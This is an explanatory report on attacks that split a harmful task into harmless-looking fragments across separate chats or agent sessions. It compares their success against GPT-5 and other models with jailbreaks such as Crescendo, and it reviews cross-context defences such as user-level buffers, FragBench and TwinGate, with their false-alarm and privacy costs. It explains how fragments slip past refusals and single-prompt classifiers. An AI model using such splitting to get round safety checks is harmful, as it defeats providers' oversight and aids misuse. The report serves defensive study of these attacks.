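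A more capable safeguard might infer the goal from part of the plan, such as eight of the twelve questions asked in one session. But when each question arrives alone, even a perfect safeguard can only estimate the probability that the customer is an attacker, which is 0.02% in the example above. A more capable safeguard can find traces that weaker ones miss, but it can't find evidence that the text doesn't contain. The assistant could ask why the customer wants to know, but an attacker can make up a reason.

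Better models may also help the attacker. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) reports experiments in which recovering a forbidden goal from scattered pieces can become easier as models improve. The paper does not establish how often such attacks happen outside the laboratory.

### Restricting a whole topic

A provider could refuse a whole topic to everyone, or even try to remove the knowledge from the model, a method called unlearning. Glukhov and colleagues did this to a version of Llama 3.1 70B. Its score on WMDP fell from 66.0% to 37.5%, but its score on a broad test of general knowledge also fell, from 82.4% to 76.0%. The splitting attack still worked about as well as before. The researchers lacked the resources to tune the unlearning, so a better version might preserve more general knowledge and protect more.

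Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes refusing sensitive topics by default and letting users unlock them by proving who they are. An identity check, at a one-time cost of less than $2 per user, might be enough for moderately risky material, while the riskiest might require a biosafety certificate. This avoids the identical-context argument because the decision to answer no longer depends only on the text, so a certified virologist and a stranger can get different replies to the same question.

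Restricting a whole topic is a greater burden when more ordinary work falls within it. Wybitul estimates from Claude usage data that requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect 0.85% of queries. That is 17 times the share that Anthropic's production classifier flagged, though an identity check is a smaller burden than a refusal for people who can pass it. The same rule for programming would affect far more people, and a food company's assistant would be of little use to the company if questions about cooking were restricted.

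Providers might limit the damage by restricting particular pieces of a topic. Wybitul points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lists precursors (the chemicals used to make a weapon) as well as the weapons themselves. However, some harmful tasks may consist entirely of pieces that legitimate users need. The proposal is also untested. Researchers in some countries may be unable to get the required certificate, and the provider would hold records linking people's real identities to their questions. A certificate also doesn't prevent its holder from combining the answers.

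## Both kinds of attack tested on the same tasks

Separate studies of jailbreaks and of tasks split across contexts use different tasks and judges, so comparing their success rates cannot settle which works better for an attacker. Brown and colleagues ran both kinds of attack on the same questions and tested how well a classifier detects the prompts used in each. They published their paper in June 2025 and revised it in April 2026.

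### Questions that show whether an attack helped

As in Sun and colleagues' benchmark, the attacker's own model has to fail the test questions and the guarded model has to refuse them, since otherwise there is no reason to attack. The guarded model also has to be able to answer them with its safeguards off. If it can't, an attack might fail for that reason rather than because the safeguards worked.

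Older tests rarely meet all these conditions. Claude models answer nearly every question in WMDP, and Brown and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o do not refuse the example tasks from Jones and colleagues. Brown's team also tried difficult maths problems and the usual requests from jailbreak research, but found none that were both hard enough and refused.

They therefore built their own question set, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD). GPT-4.1 wrote multiple-choice biology questions modelled on those in WMDP, and three filters removed questions that lacked a reliable answer, that guarded models did not refuse, or that weak models could answer. The first round produced 3,000 candidates, of which 15 passed all three filters. They then listed ten harmful topics that those 15 did not cover and ran two more rounds, which added 26 and 16 questions. Finally, they dropped the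 seven most repetitive questions, leaving 50.

The paper reports 4,800 candidate questions, but the three rounds in its appendix add up to 7,500. On either count, at most about 1% were kept. The comparison therefore covers a narrow set of questions, chosen because an attacker would have a reason to want the strong model's help with them and difficulty getting it.

The correct answers also come from models. Brown and colleagues assume that whoever builds such a test can use strong models without refusal training, which developers often keep for internal work. These models would write the questions and agree on the answers, so a mistake they share would get through the filter.

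### Misuse uplift

A high score does not by itself show that the guarded model helped, because the attacker's own model might have scored as well without it. The researchers therefore measure misuse uplift, which is

uplift = accuracy with the guarded strong model − accuracy of the weak model alone

In the main experiment the weak model is Qwen2.5-7B, which does no better than guessing on these questions. Each question has four options, so its accuracy without help is about 25%. If it gets 45% right with the strong model's help, the uplift is about 20 percentage points.

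The same formula works for a jailbreak. The attacker gets the answer directly from the strong model, and the weak model's score measures how well the attacker could have done with the weak model alone.

### Results on GPT-5 and other targets

The jailbreaks included Crescendo, which escalates over several turns, and three single-turn attacks. One adds machine-written text to the question, and the other two use a model to search for a better prompt. Each attack could call the target model at most 12 times per question.

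| How the attacker used GPT-5 | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Asked the question directly | 1.3% |
| Crescendo | 13.0% |
| Best single-turn jailbreak | 18.7% |
| Split the question with Qwen2.5-7B | 45.3% |
| Split it with a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to write better sub-questions | 50.6% |

The improved version learned from 700 examples of o3-mini dividing harmless exam questions, so its training required no harmful data. When Qwen did every step without a strong model, it scored between 27.6% and 33.2%, and the training made little difference. GPT-5's help added about 17 to 23 points when measured against those scores instead of pure guessing.

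Splitting also did best against o3 and GPT-4o, but a jailbreak did better against o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Brown and colleagues write that splitting also did best against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but their table shows 46.0% for splitting and 46.7% for a jailbreak. On 50 questions, that gap is about a third of a question, so the two attacks tied. Their general claim that splitting outperforms the best jailbreaks therefore holds for only some of the targets.

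### Why splitting helps most where refusals are strongest

A jailbreak's score depends on how often the target answers and how often those answers are right:

score = share of questions answered × accuracy on those questions

Suppose a jailbroken model is correct on 80% of the questions it answers. If it answers 90% of the questions, the attacker scores 72%. If it answers only 20%, the attacker scores 16%, even though the model is just as capable.

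When an attacker splits a question, the target never has to agree to answer the whole of it, so strong refusals lower the attack's score much less than they lower the jailbreak's. This explains the large gap between the two attacks on GPT-5, even though GPT-5 also refused about half of the sub-questions. By contrast, o3-mini routinely answered the questions when asked directly, so splitting had few refusals to get around, and the training that improved splitting elsewhere did not help.

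Splitting also has drawbacks. The small model may leave something important out of its sub-questions, and it chooses the final answer even though it knows the least. When the target is willing to answer the original question, splitting adds these drawbacks without any benefit, which fits its lower scores on WMDP.

Splitting did not help on WMDP, which also rules out the idea that it helped on BSD by giving the model more chance to think. On BSD, more sub-questions raised accuracy when GPT-4.1 answered them for Mixtral 8x22B, but not when Mixtral answered them itself, so the improvement came from GPT-4.1's answers.

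The researchers also wrote 15 cybersecurity questions. Splitting still helped on these, but less than in biology, and they attribute this partly to models refusing fewer of the cybersecurity questions to begin with. Fifteen questions are too few to measure the difference reliably.

### Guessing, small numbers and weakened jailbreaks

GPT-5 scored 18.7% under the best jailbreak, worse than random guessing, because the test counts a refusal as a wrong answer. By the formula for misuse uplift, the jailbreak left the attacker about six points worse off than using Qwen alone. A sensible attacker wouldn't accept that loss and would guess whenever GPT-5 refused.

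Guessing could raise the jailbreak's score a good deal. If GPT-5 answered only the 18.7% that it got right and refused the rest, random guesses on the refusals would bring the total to

18.7 + 81.3 / 4 ≈ 39.0%

This is the most that guessing could add on average, because any wrong answers from GPT-5 would leave fewer refusals to replace with guesses. The split attack's score already includes guesses, since Qwen is instructed to choose an option every time. The split attack's lead would therefore shrink from 32 points to about 12.

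With 50 questions, the margin of error for the difference between two such scores is nearly 20 points, ignoring that both attacks faced the same questions. Chance could easily produce a 12-point lead, but not the original 32-point lead. The comparison is good evidence that GPT-5's refusals hinder jailbreaks more than splitting, and weaker evidence about how much more useful information the split attack obtains.

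The multiple-choice format also favours splitting because Qwen sees the four options when it writes the sub-questions, so it can ask about each one and rule some out. By contrast, a customer trying to recreate a sauce has no list of four recipes that includes the right one.

The jailbreaks were also weaker than they might have been. To fit them into 12 calls, Brown and colleagues cut one of the search methods to two rounds. For the attack that adds text, they used additions written by Llama 3 8B, hoping these would transfer to much stronger targets. Real attackers can make hundreds of attempts, and repeated attempts have raised success rates considerably in other tests. But each extra attempt also gives the provider another suspicious prompt to detect.

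The researchers also combined the two methods by applying jailbreaks to the fragments, using 126 easier questions with Llama 3.1 8B as the target. Splitting alone scored 84%, and adding jailbreaks raised the score to 87%, a difference of about four questions. The researchers expect the combination to be easier to detect than splitting alone.

### How the result changes with a stronger attacking model

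Qwen2.5-7B is small enough to run on a good laptop, but many attackers could rent hardware to run a much larger model. Brown and colleagues repeated the test with four larger open-weight models, using six sub-questions per question and no special training. The first column gives each model's score without help. For Kimi K2, that score is derived from its uplift with Gemini.

| Attacker's own model | Alone | With GPT-5 | With Gemini 2.5 |
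|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34% | 71% | 81% |
| Kimi K2 | 50% | 76% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 78% | 88% |
| Qwen3-235B | 73% | 73% | 85% |

Qwen2.5-72B scored 68% by itself, well above the 50.6% that the smaller Qwen model reached with GPT-5's help. An attacker who can run the larger model would therefore do better using it alone than pairing the smaller one with GPT-5. Adding GPT-5 to Qwen3-235B produced no measurable improvement.

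The uplift looks much larger for Llama and Kimi partly because both refused some questions when asked directly. Without those refusals, their scores in the first column would be higher and the uplift smaller. A provider that wants to estimate how much its model adds should therefore compare it with the best unguarded model an attacker could run, using questions hard enough for that model to fail. BSD's difficulty filter used a 7-billion-parameter model, so its question set is too easy for this purpose.

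Gemini still added 12 to 20 points for the two Qwen models, so stronger attackers can benefit too. The researchers also point out that a provider's service may help even an attacker who already has an equally good model, because the service runs faster or has access to better tools. A test of accuracy alone would not measure those advantages.

Misuse uplift also doesn't measure whether an attacker keeps the capability after losing access to the strong model. In the split attack, the strong model has to answer new sub-questions for each task, so the provider could in principle cut the attacker off halfway. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) describes a related attack that uses a guarded model's answers to train an open one. After the training, the attacker runs only the open model, which the provider can't cut off.

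### Detecting a jailbreak prompt and a fragment

Brown and colleagues compared how visible the attacks are by giving single prompts to Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter safety classifier from Meta. Some were jailbreak prompts from PAIR, one of the methods that search for a better prompt, and others were fragments of split questions.

| Classifier | AUC on jailbreak prompts | AUC on fragments |
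|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 as released | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Llama Guard 3 after training on the attacks | 0.89 | 0.76 |

On fragments, the released classifier did little better than guessing. Training helped with both kinds of prompt, but the trained classifier still did only slightly better on fragments than the released one had done on jailbreaks. The defender also had a considerable advantage in training, with access to a fifth of the attack prompts and knowledge of the attacker's model and subject.

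These figures do not show how well the classifier would distinguish attacks from ordinary traffic. The "harmless" test prompts came from WMDP questions, which the researchers treated as safe because models answer them, and had been put through the same attack. The classifier therefore had to distinguish one jailbroken biology question from another, or one biology fragment from another. In practice, a jailbreak's strange form can also help a classifier detect it, but here both groups had that form. Jailbreaks may thus be easier to detect than the table suggests, and the gap between the two kinds of attack may be wider.

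Fragments are even harder to screen for when they are rare. One test used a check of single prompts set to catch 90% of the harmful fragments. About 16% of its flags were correct when one prompt in ten was harmful, and 1.5% were correct when one in a hundred was. These figures imply that the check flagged roughly half of the harmless prompts. An attacker can make the problem worse by sending many innocent questions along with the fragments. The paper proposes keeping each user's most suspicious prompts in a buffer and judging them together.

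By contrast, 12 of the 14 monitor versions that Pramod and colleagues tested had an AUC above 0.90 on divided tasks. Those monitors judged the agent's actions, and most had access to the whole transcript, whereas Llama Guard received only one fragment. When the researchers inserted harmless requests into the harmful transcripts, the AUC changed by at most 0.012 and recall fell by no more than five percentage points. This is consistent with the poor results on rare fragments, because AUC does not depend on how rare the harmful cases are.

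### Evidence from 2026 models

The newest model with published scores above is GPT-5, released in August 2025. Isak and Dressman's experiment on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol is a useful follow-up, but it compares ways of delivering the same parts of a task and does not compare splitting with the best available jailbreak. Other recent tests cover only one of the two kinds of attack.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* gave 253 harmful tasks to seven agents, first whole and then as three to nine subtasks. The researchers cleared the conversation between subtasks, so only changes to files and other parts of the working environment carried over. They counted a divided task as refused if the agent refused any part of it, and as successful only if the final result passed every check.

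| Agent's model | Refused, whole | Refused, split | Succeeded, whole | Succeeded, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0.0% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0.0% | 48.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0.0% | 64.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0.0% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

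Splitting got past most refusals even on the strongest models. A version of Llama 3.1 8B without refusals completed none of the whole tasks, so the strong agents supplied ability that a weak attacker lacks. But the whole tasks were plain harmful requests without a jailbreak, so the table shows that splitting works much better than asking outright, but not whether a good jailbreak would have worked better still. Splitting was also more likely to succeed because the benchmark's subtasks were deliberately harmless, and three safety classifiers labelled about 97% of them harmless.

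The two newest closed models had lower success rates than GPT-5 when tasks were split. Safety training explains only part of this difference. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 7.5 percentage points more of the split tasks than GPT-5, but its success rate was 16.2 points lower. After reading the transcripts, the researchers attributed the failures to overthinking. Developers will want to fix that fault, so providers should not rely on it for protection. The researchers also ran each of the larger models only once.

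Refusing a fragment may not deny the attacker much either, since a model can withhold part of an answer and still provide something useful. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* used an unguarded 14-billion-parameter model to turn each of 600 harmful goals into five neutral questions. GPT-5.2 fully refused 1.8% of the questions and partly refused another 19.2%, the highest rate of partial refusal among the eight models tested. Its combined answers were still competitive in usefulness with those of the other strong models. However, language models judged which answers were more useful, and the experiment varied only the model that answered.

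Evidence about jailbreaks on newer models points the other way. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* measured an average loss of ability of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort. When a jailbreak gets an answer from a strong model, that answer is now better than it used to be, but stronger refusals and classifiers make getting one less likely. These changes push a jailbreak's score in opposite directions. Splitting's large lead on GPT-5 could therefore have grown or shrunk on the models of 2026, and finding out would take a new test of both attacks on the same questions.

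## Defences that link requests across contexts

A provider that keeps records can compare requests from separate contexts. It has to choose what to keep, how to tell which requests belong together, and what to do about a group that looks harmful. Researchers have tested three different designs. Brown and colleagues keep a short list of each user's most suspicious prompts. Mehta and colleagues link agents' actions in a graph. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares each request with earlier ones from all users, without using any information about who sent them.

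| Design | What it stores | How it links requests | What it outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-level buffer | Up to 30 prompts per user | By account | A verdict on the user |
| FragBench's graph detector | Logs of agents' tool calls and results | By session, shared files and addresses, and similar text | A score for each event and each chain of events |
| TwinGate | Two lists of numbers and a verdict for each past request | By meaning | A verdict on the newest request |

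Computer-vision researchers tried this kind of defence before chatbots. Some attacks on image classifiers send many slightly different versions of one picture, so a defence can compare each new picture with recent ones to find near-copies. Brown and colleagues note that an attack designed to avoid such comparisons defeated even an improved version of this defence. Fragments of a task are harder to link than near-copies, because a question about vinegar and a question about onions have few words in common.

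### A buffer of each user's most suspicious prompts

A simple way to use a customer's history is to give a classifier their most recent prompts. Brown and colleagues tried this, but the classifier's context length limited them to fewer than 100 prompts at a time. Even a suspicious fragment of a harmful task drops out as new prompts arrive.

A version of Llama Guard 3 trained on split questions scores each prompt, and their buffer stores each user's 30 highest-scoring prompts instead of the most recent ones. When the user sends another prompt, a second model reads the stored ones, from most to least suspicious, and labels the user harmful or harmless. If the label is harmful, the service refuses that user's later requests.

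Suppose a customer of the sauce company has asked 300 questions over several months. Those about vinegar, onions and thickening might each score slightly higher than those about delivery times. They would then stay in the buffer together, even if they were asked weeks apart, and the second model could detect that together they amount to a request for a recipe.

The benefit depended heavily on the second model. AUC rose from 0.71 on single prompts to 0.86 on buffers for Llama-3-70B, a general model, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 for the smaller, tuned Llama Guard. Brown and colleagues attribute the larger model's advantage on buffers of 30 prompts to its greater ability to learn from context. Harmless traffic weakened the signal for every classifier they tried.

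The test used simulated users, whose histories the researchers built by drawing between 10 and 400 prompts at random. The harmless users sent only fragments of WMDP biology questions, so they looked more like attackers than most real customers would. The harmful users also sent fragments of BSD questions, which guarded models refuse. Attacks in the paper's main experiment used at most 12 calls per question, so a user with 100 BSD fragments would have had to work on at least nine questions. The test therefore partly measures whether the second model notices a large number of suspicious prompts, but somebody who wants the answer to one question would send far fewer.

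The test also uses a history that already exists, so it does not show how many fragments the strong model would have answered before the first flag. But the researchers define success as catching the attacker before the task is complete.

### A graph of what agents do

*FragBench*, published in May 2026, starts from public reports of 24 cyberattack campaigns. The reports directly documented attackers using a language model in 13 of them, and the evidence for the other 11 was weaker or absent. Mehta and colleagues had Claude Opus divide each campaign into 4 to 16 fragments, then made 100 variations of each campaign by changing details such as file names. Agents carried out the fragments in separate sessions on an isolated network with fake targets, and the researchers logged every tool call and its result.

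Each point in the graph is an event, either a call or a result, and lines join events that seem related. Some lines join events from the same session, such as a call and its result or two consecutive actions. Others join events that mention the same file, web address or computer, even in different sessions. If one agent saves notes on vinegar in a file called "sauce" and an agent in another session opens that file, the detector links the two events. A file or address that appears in very many events gives only a weak link. Lines also join events with nearly identical text, in case nothing else connects them.

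The detector groups linked events into chains and estimates the probability p that each event belongs to an attack. A chain gets the score of its most suspicious event:

chain score = max(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

The best detectors were graph neural networks, which classify each event partly by its neighbours and its neighbours' neighbours. The four networks had F1 scores between 0.936 and 0.956, and three simpler classifiers scored between 0.878 and 0.905. These scores are calculated over individual events, so they do not measure what share of attacks or attackers the system would identify.

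### How FragBench's data affects its scores

Mehta and colleagues compare these scores with the near-chance performance of their single-prompt safety judge. But they had reworded the fragments to satisfy that judge, which accepted only about 60% of them before the rewording. The comparison therefore shows that another detector can find attacks selected to get past the judge, but not how much better that detector would be on fragments in general.

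The judge reads the user's requests, while the detector uses the agent's actions. Pramod and colleagues found that a monitor can often recognise a divided task from single actions. All seven FragBench detectors receive the same 121 numbers about each event, only 23 of which describe links that can cross sessions. Comparing the detectors therefore cannot show how much of the score comes from linking sessions rather than from the actions themselves.

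The researchers deliberately created some of the links between sessions. They usually had one fragment write to a file and gave the next fragment the file's name, so that later fragments could use earlier results. An attacker's agents may well need to do the same, but a customer who asks cooking questions and combines the answers on paper leaves no shared file for a detector to find.

A more serious doubt is that a detector could do well by telling invented logs from recorded ones. The attack logs came from agents that really ran, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 made up the harmless ones, including file contents and error messages. The researchers gave it target sizes for requests and responses and had it add errors to roughly 30% of the fragments. These choices could affect detection because the numbers that describe an event include its size, whether it succeeded and its place in the session, but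 not the meaning of its text.

Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets may differ in ways they did not measure. In an early version, every harmless task took a single session, which made the sets almost trivial to separate, and they corrected that. Running harmless tasks in the same environment would have been a stronger test, but they considered it too expensive. Variations of the same 24 campaigns also seem to be in both the training and test data, so the scores are weak evidence of performance on an unfamiliar kind of attack.

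On the campaign with very few attack events, the best detector's accuracy was 94.7%, so it flagged roughly 5% of harmless events. A detector with that false-positive rate can reach an overall F1 of 0.956 only if at least a third of the test events are attack events. If one event in 1,000 came from an attack, only about 2% of the flags would be correct, even if the detector caught every attack event.

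The graph is still a promising way to organise evidence about agents, because it can show an investigator which file or address connects two sessions. However, it was tested on logs of attacks that had already run.

### Linking requests by meaning

TwinGate, published in April 2026, does not use accounts. Sun, Li and colleagues assume that requests from all users arrive in one stream with no reliable way to identify the senders, so the system uses only the text of the requests.

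TwinGate uses two models called encoders, each of which turns a request into a vector, or list of numbers. One is an ordinary pretrained model that the researchers left unchanged, and it gives similar vectors to texts with much the same literal meaning. They trained the other to give similar vectors to fragments of the same harmful goal, even if the fragments look unrelated.

The training data included the complete harmful requests as well as their fragments. A question about vinegar and one about onions have little to do with each other, but both have something to do with a request for the secret recipe, so the full request helps to draw them together. For a fragment with vector z and another text from the same harmful goal with vector z₊, training reduces

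loss = −log [ exp(z · z₊ / τ) / Σ exp(z · zⱼ / τ) ]

averaged over all such pairs. The product z · z₊ grows as the two vectors become more similar. The sum covers every other text in the training batch, and the constant τ controls how much small differences in similarity matter. Harmless texts appear only in the sum, so training pushes them away from harmful fragments without pulling them towards one another. When the researchers tried pulling related harmless requests together as well, detection became much worse.

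When a new request arrives, TwinGate looks for an earlier one with nearly the same literal meaning. If it finds one, it repeats the earlier verdict. Otherwise, it compares the trained encoder's vector for the new request with those of all stored requests, and refuses if any is close enough. If none is, the model answers. TwinGate then adds the new vectors and the verdict to its records.

Repeating earlier verdicts protects people who ask common questions from being refused by mistake. Without that step, the thousandth customer to ask about delivery times might be refused because the trained encoder places the question next to the previous 999.

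### What TwinGate catches

Sun, Li and colleagues collected 8,681 harmful goals, about 250,000 harmless tasks that they also split into fragments, and about 604,000 unrelated harmless requests. They kept a tenth of the data for testing, with no goal in both the training and test sets. TwinGate caught more than 76% of the harmful goals at a false-positive rate below 0.2%.

The same three models split both the harmful and the harmless tasks, so TwinGate could not tell them apart just by recognising how a particular model writes fragments. It also did only slightly worse on attacks split by a model left out of its training. TwinGate provides stronger evidence than FragBench that detection does not depend on the splitting model's writing style.

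TwinGate refuses a request if it finds a single match in its records. In a test with one version of each attack, the first refusal came at position 2.65 on average, so the attacker had already received an average of 1.65 answers. Requiring two matches lowered recall from 77% to 73%, and requiring three lowered it to 51%. The first fragment of a new goal normally gets through, because the records contain nothing for it to match.

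Recall counts a goal as caught if TwinGate refuses at least one of its fragments, even if the attack still succeeds. The researchers therefore tested an automated attacker that could try again after a refusal. It succeeded about 99% of the time without TwinGate and 9% with it. Attackers who adapted to the defence, including one with a full copy of the system, succeeded at most 18% of the time. These success rates with TwinGate are lower than the 24% of goals missed in the main test. Sun, Li and colleagues attribute this to failed attempts also entering the records, which makes later fragments easier to match.

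They also derive a limit on how many fragments of one goal can avoid matching one another:

n ≤ (2R / r)ᵈ

R is the size of the region where the encoder places the goal's fragments, r is the smallest distance that avoids a match, and d is that region's number of dimensions. The limit may be too loose to be very reassuring. If 2R/r were 1.5 and d were 20, it would allow about 3,300 fragments, so the simulated attacks are more informative than the theorem.

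TwinGate easily beat a monitor that judges recent requests together. The monitor flagged more than 10% of harmless requests. The comparison favours TwinGate, however, because Chen and colleagues created the monitor's design to follow one conversation, and the researchers ran it on a mixture of requests from unrelated people.

### Innocent people who ask for the same fragment

Without user identities, TwinGate cannot distinguish two related requests from one attacker from two sent by strangers. If a stored question about vinegar leads it to refuse a question about onions, it does so no matter who asked about vinegar. It then also refuses anyone who later asks nearly the same onion question, as long as the earlier verdict stays in its records.

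Sun, Zhao and colleagues, a different group, described this problem with pieces A, B and C. TwinGate can reduce the harm to strangers only if attackers' fragments differ from ordinary people's questions.

TwinGate's reported false-positive rate is below 0.2% across all the harmless requests tested, but it could be much higher among people who really need one of the fragments. The harmless requests cover general conversation, coding and other everyday tasks, and Sun, Li and colleagues did not collect them to match the harmful fragments. The benchmark by Sun, Zhao and colleagues would be a useful additional test because it contains harmless requests for the same pieces that attackers need.

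### How many alarms would be correct

Harmful goals are likely to be far rarer in real traffic than in a test. Suppose one case in 100,000 is malicious. Among ten million cases, 100 are malicious and 9,999,900 are harmless. With a recall of 76% and a false-positive rate of 0.2%, the system flags 76 malicious cases and about 20,000 harmless ones. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is then

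76 / (76 + 20,000) ≈ 0.4%

However, TwinGate's recall counts harmful goals, while its false-positive rate counts single harmless requests, so the calculation above works only if each harmless case is a single request.

If a case is instead a person who sends 20 requests, a harmless person has more chances to trigger a false alarm. Assuming the errors are independent, the probability of at least one is

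1 − 0.998²⁰ ≈ 3.9%

The system would then flag about 390,000 harmless people along with the 76 attackers, and precision would fall to about 0.02%. False flags may be concentrated among people who work on sensitive subjects, which would reduce the number of harmless people affected but make the service worse for that group.

Under the more favourable calculation, half the flags would be correct only if the false-positive rate were about one in 130,000, roughly 260 times lower than 0.2%. The true proportion of malicious cases is also unknown. If it were one in 10,000, precision would be about ten times higher.

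Low precision matters less when a false alarm has mild consequences. When TwinGate wrongly flags a request, it refuses only that request, which annoys an innocent user but is much less serious than losing an account. However, TwinGate handles more than 1,700 requests a second on four processors, and at that speed a 0.2% false-positive rate means about 290,000 wrong refusals a day.

A provider could also use the flag to decide which cases get a more resource-intensive check. TwinGate's flag multiplies the odds that a case is malicious by 0.76/0.002 = 380. A second check with the same two rates and independent errors would raise precision from 0.4% to about 59%, but the two together would catch only 58 of the 100 attacks. Two checks that use the same text probably make some of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. A check that uses account history or tool logs might add more new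 information.

### Knowing who sent a request

The user-level buffer assumes that a provider can trace all of a person's requests to one stable account. Someone with several accounts can leave an incomplete record in each. Brown and colleagues respond that opening accounts repeatedly takes time and money, that switching between them may look unusual, and that banks already have to verify their customers. A model provider might one day use payment records to help establish who is behind an account. Brown and colleagues did not test any of these obstacles in their experiments.

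Sharing one account among many people causes the opposite problem. If the sauce company sends all its customers' messages to the provider under one account, the buffer holds the 30 most suspicious prompts from thousands of people. Together, these prompts may seem to come from one determined attacker, and blocking the account would cut off every customer. The user IDs that Anthropic advises businesses to supply would help if each business assigned them reliably.

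Stronger identity checks would make records easier to link, but they would also reduce privacy for people with good reasons to ask sensitive questions anonymously. Wybitul's proposal limits this loss of privacy by requiring checks only for certain subjects. This works less well for split tasks, because the provider may also need to link questions outside those subjects.

### Keeping records without keeping too much

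A provider can link a fragment to an earlier one only if it still has some record of the earlier one. Keeping records longer forces an attacker to work more slowly to avoid being linked, but it also means the provider holds more information about everyone else.

The buffer needs little storage because it keeps at most 30 prompts per user. But it stores them as readable text linked to an account, and the prompts that score as most suspicious may include some of the most private, such as a worried parent's question about poisoning. TwinGate's records have no names attached, but they cover every request, even though the system never produces evidence that most users did anything suspicious.

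TwinGate can also hold only about six million past requests per processor before it slows down sharply, which is about an hour of traffic at 1,700 requests a second. Sun, Li and colleagues reject unlimited storage because it would exhaust the hardware and because long retention conflicts with privacy principles. Instead, they merge similar records and delete those that have gone longest without a match.

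With merging, detection remained good when the records had room for only a quarter of the requests, and began to decline noticeably at 15%. At a quarter, the same processor would cover about four hours. A provider could buy more hardware or use a larger database, but the experiment does not show how well the method works when fragments arrive weeks apart.

A graph of agents' actions requires even more detailed logs, including file names, addresses and the text of tool calls. When agents run on a company's systems, these logs can contain trade secrets and customer information. The company might prefer to keep the logs itself, and the model provider would then need its help to build the graph.

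### What a human reviewer would need

Human review can catch some false alarms before they lead to a ban, but it takes a lot of time when most alarms are false. In the more favourable calculation, a reviewer who spent five minutes on each of the 20,076 flagged cases would need about 1,670 hours, or 22 hours for each real attack. A provider would therefore have to sort the cases first, perhaps by the seriousness of the suspected goal.

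Reviewers would also have very different evidence. The user-level buffer gives them 30 prompts from one account, which they can search for a common purpose. The graph gives them a chain of actions and the reasons for linking them. TwinGate can identify a stored request that resembles the new one, but no names are attached, so a reviewer could not establish that the same person sent both. Its output is therefore much better suited to automatically refusing one request than to making a decision about a person.

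A reviewer with a complete history may still be unable to tell whether the customer wants to copy the company's sauce or make dinner. In that case, asking the customer, temporarily restricting help with that subject or waiting for more evidence may be fairer than closing the account.

### What developers report about account-level monitoring

Developers already monitor and penalise accounts, though they have publicly disclosed more about the penalties than about how they link requests. The AI Brief, a news aggregator, summarises an OpenAI policy under which the company may disable an account, ban the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. OpenAI must have some way to connect accounts to enforce such a ban, but the summary does not cover how well that method works.

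In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reports that its monitoring can stop potentially unauthorised activity. It also limits advanced cybersecurity work with GPT-6 Astra to a group of testers at first, and plans to widen access for defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. This restriction means fewer people can obtain the most sensitive fragments, so OpenAI has fewer accounts to watch.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model cooperates with misuse less than any other model the company tested. That result covers the model's own behaviour, so it does not show whether a safeguard would connect harmless-looking requests from separate sessions. According to NeuralTrust, a security company, Anthropic's cyber safeguards for Opus 5 combine a probe with a classifier, and verified defenders can have some blocks lifted. The probe and classifier work on conversations, while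 verification depends on who the customer is.

Anthropic summarises interactions and then looks for patterns across an account, which is closer to the research designs. It has also described Clio, a tool that groups conversations from many users and can reveal coordinated abuse, but Brown and colleagues point out that the work on Clio includes no quantitative evaluation of this use. These public accounts show that providers can act on patterns across sessions, but they omit the recall and false-positive rates needed to compare the providers' systems with the three research designs.

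### When fragments go to different providers

All three designs rely on one service's records. If the customer asks one company's model about vinegar and another's about onions, neither company has a record of both questions.

This can cost a great deal of evidence. In the earlier example, where each fragment doubled the odds, a provider that linked all twelve put the probability of an attacker at 29%. If two providers each received six, each would calculate

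2⁶ / (2⁶ + 9,999) ≈ 0.6%

If a user splits a harmful task between two companies' models, combining the companies' records would restore the lost evidence, but the companies would need to recognise the same person in both sets or link the requests by meaning. Sharing names and prompts would expose a lot of information about innocent users. Sharing vectors that represent the prompts might expose less, but both companies would have to use the same encoder, and a match would still not prove that one person sent both requests.

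Under a narrower arrangement, providers would share information about accounts only after one of them had confirmed serious misuse. This would help the others recognise a known attacker, but it would not help anyone discover a task whose fragments looked harmless at every provider.

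## Agents that carry files and memory between contexts

An attacker who splits a harmful task across separate chats has to copy the answers out and combine them elsewhere. An agent can combine them itself, because one session can write an answer to a file that a later session opens and uses. The attacker still keeps the overall purpose out of each request, but the agent combines the answers on a system that somebody could inspect.

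Agents already pass material between sessions for ordinary reasons. According to *Bad Memory* (2026), coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex keep notes in plain-text files, which the software loads at the start of each session and the agent can update. Project folders, logs, support tickets and databases can also carry material between sessions, as the shared files in FragBench did.

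### One note in two sessions

Suppose the sauce company offers customers an agent with a folder for saved work. On Monday a customer asks which vinegar suits tomatoes and has the agent save the answer as a note. In later sessions that week, the agent adds notes on onions and thickening. On Friday the customer opens a new session and asks the agent to turn the notes into one set of cooking instructions.

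| | What the context contains | What the folder contains | Where the purpose could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday's session | The company's instructions, the vinegar question and the answer | A note on vinegar | Nowhere, since any cook could ask this |
| Thursday night | No session is running | Notes on vinegar, onions and thickening | In the folder, if someone reads the notes together |
| Friday's session | The company's instructions, the request to combine the notes, and every note the agent opens | The notes and the finished recipe | In the context, once the agent has opened the notes |

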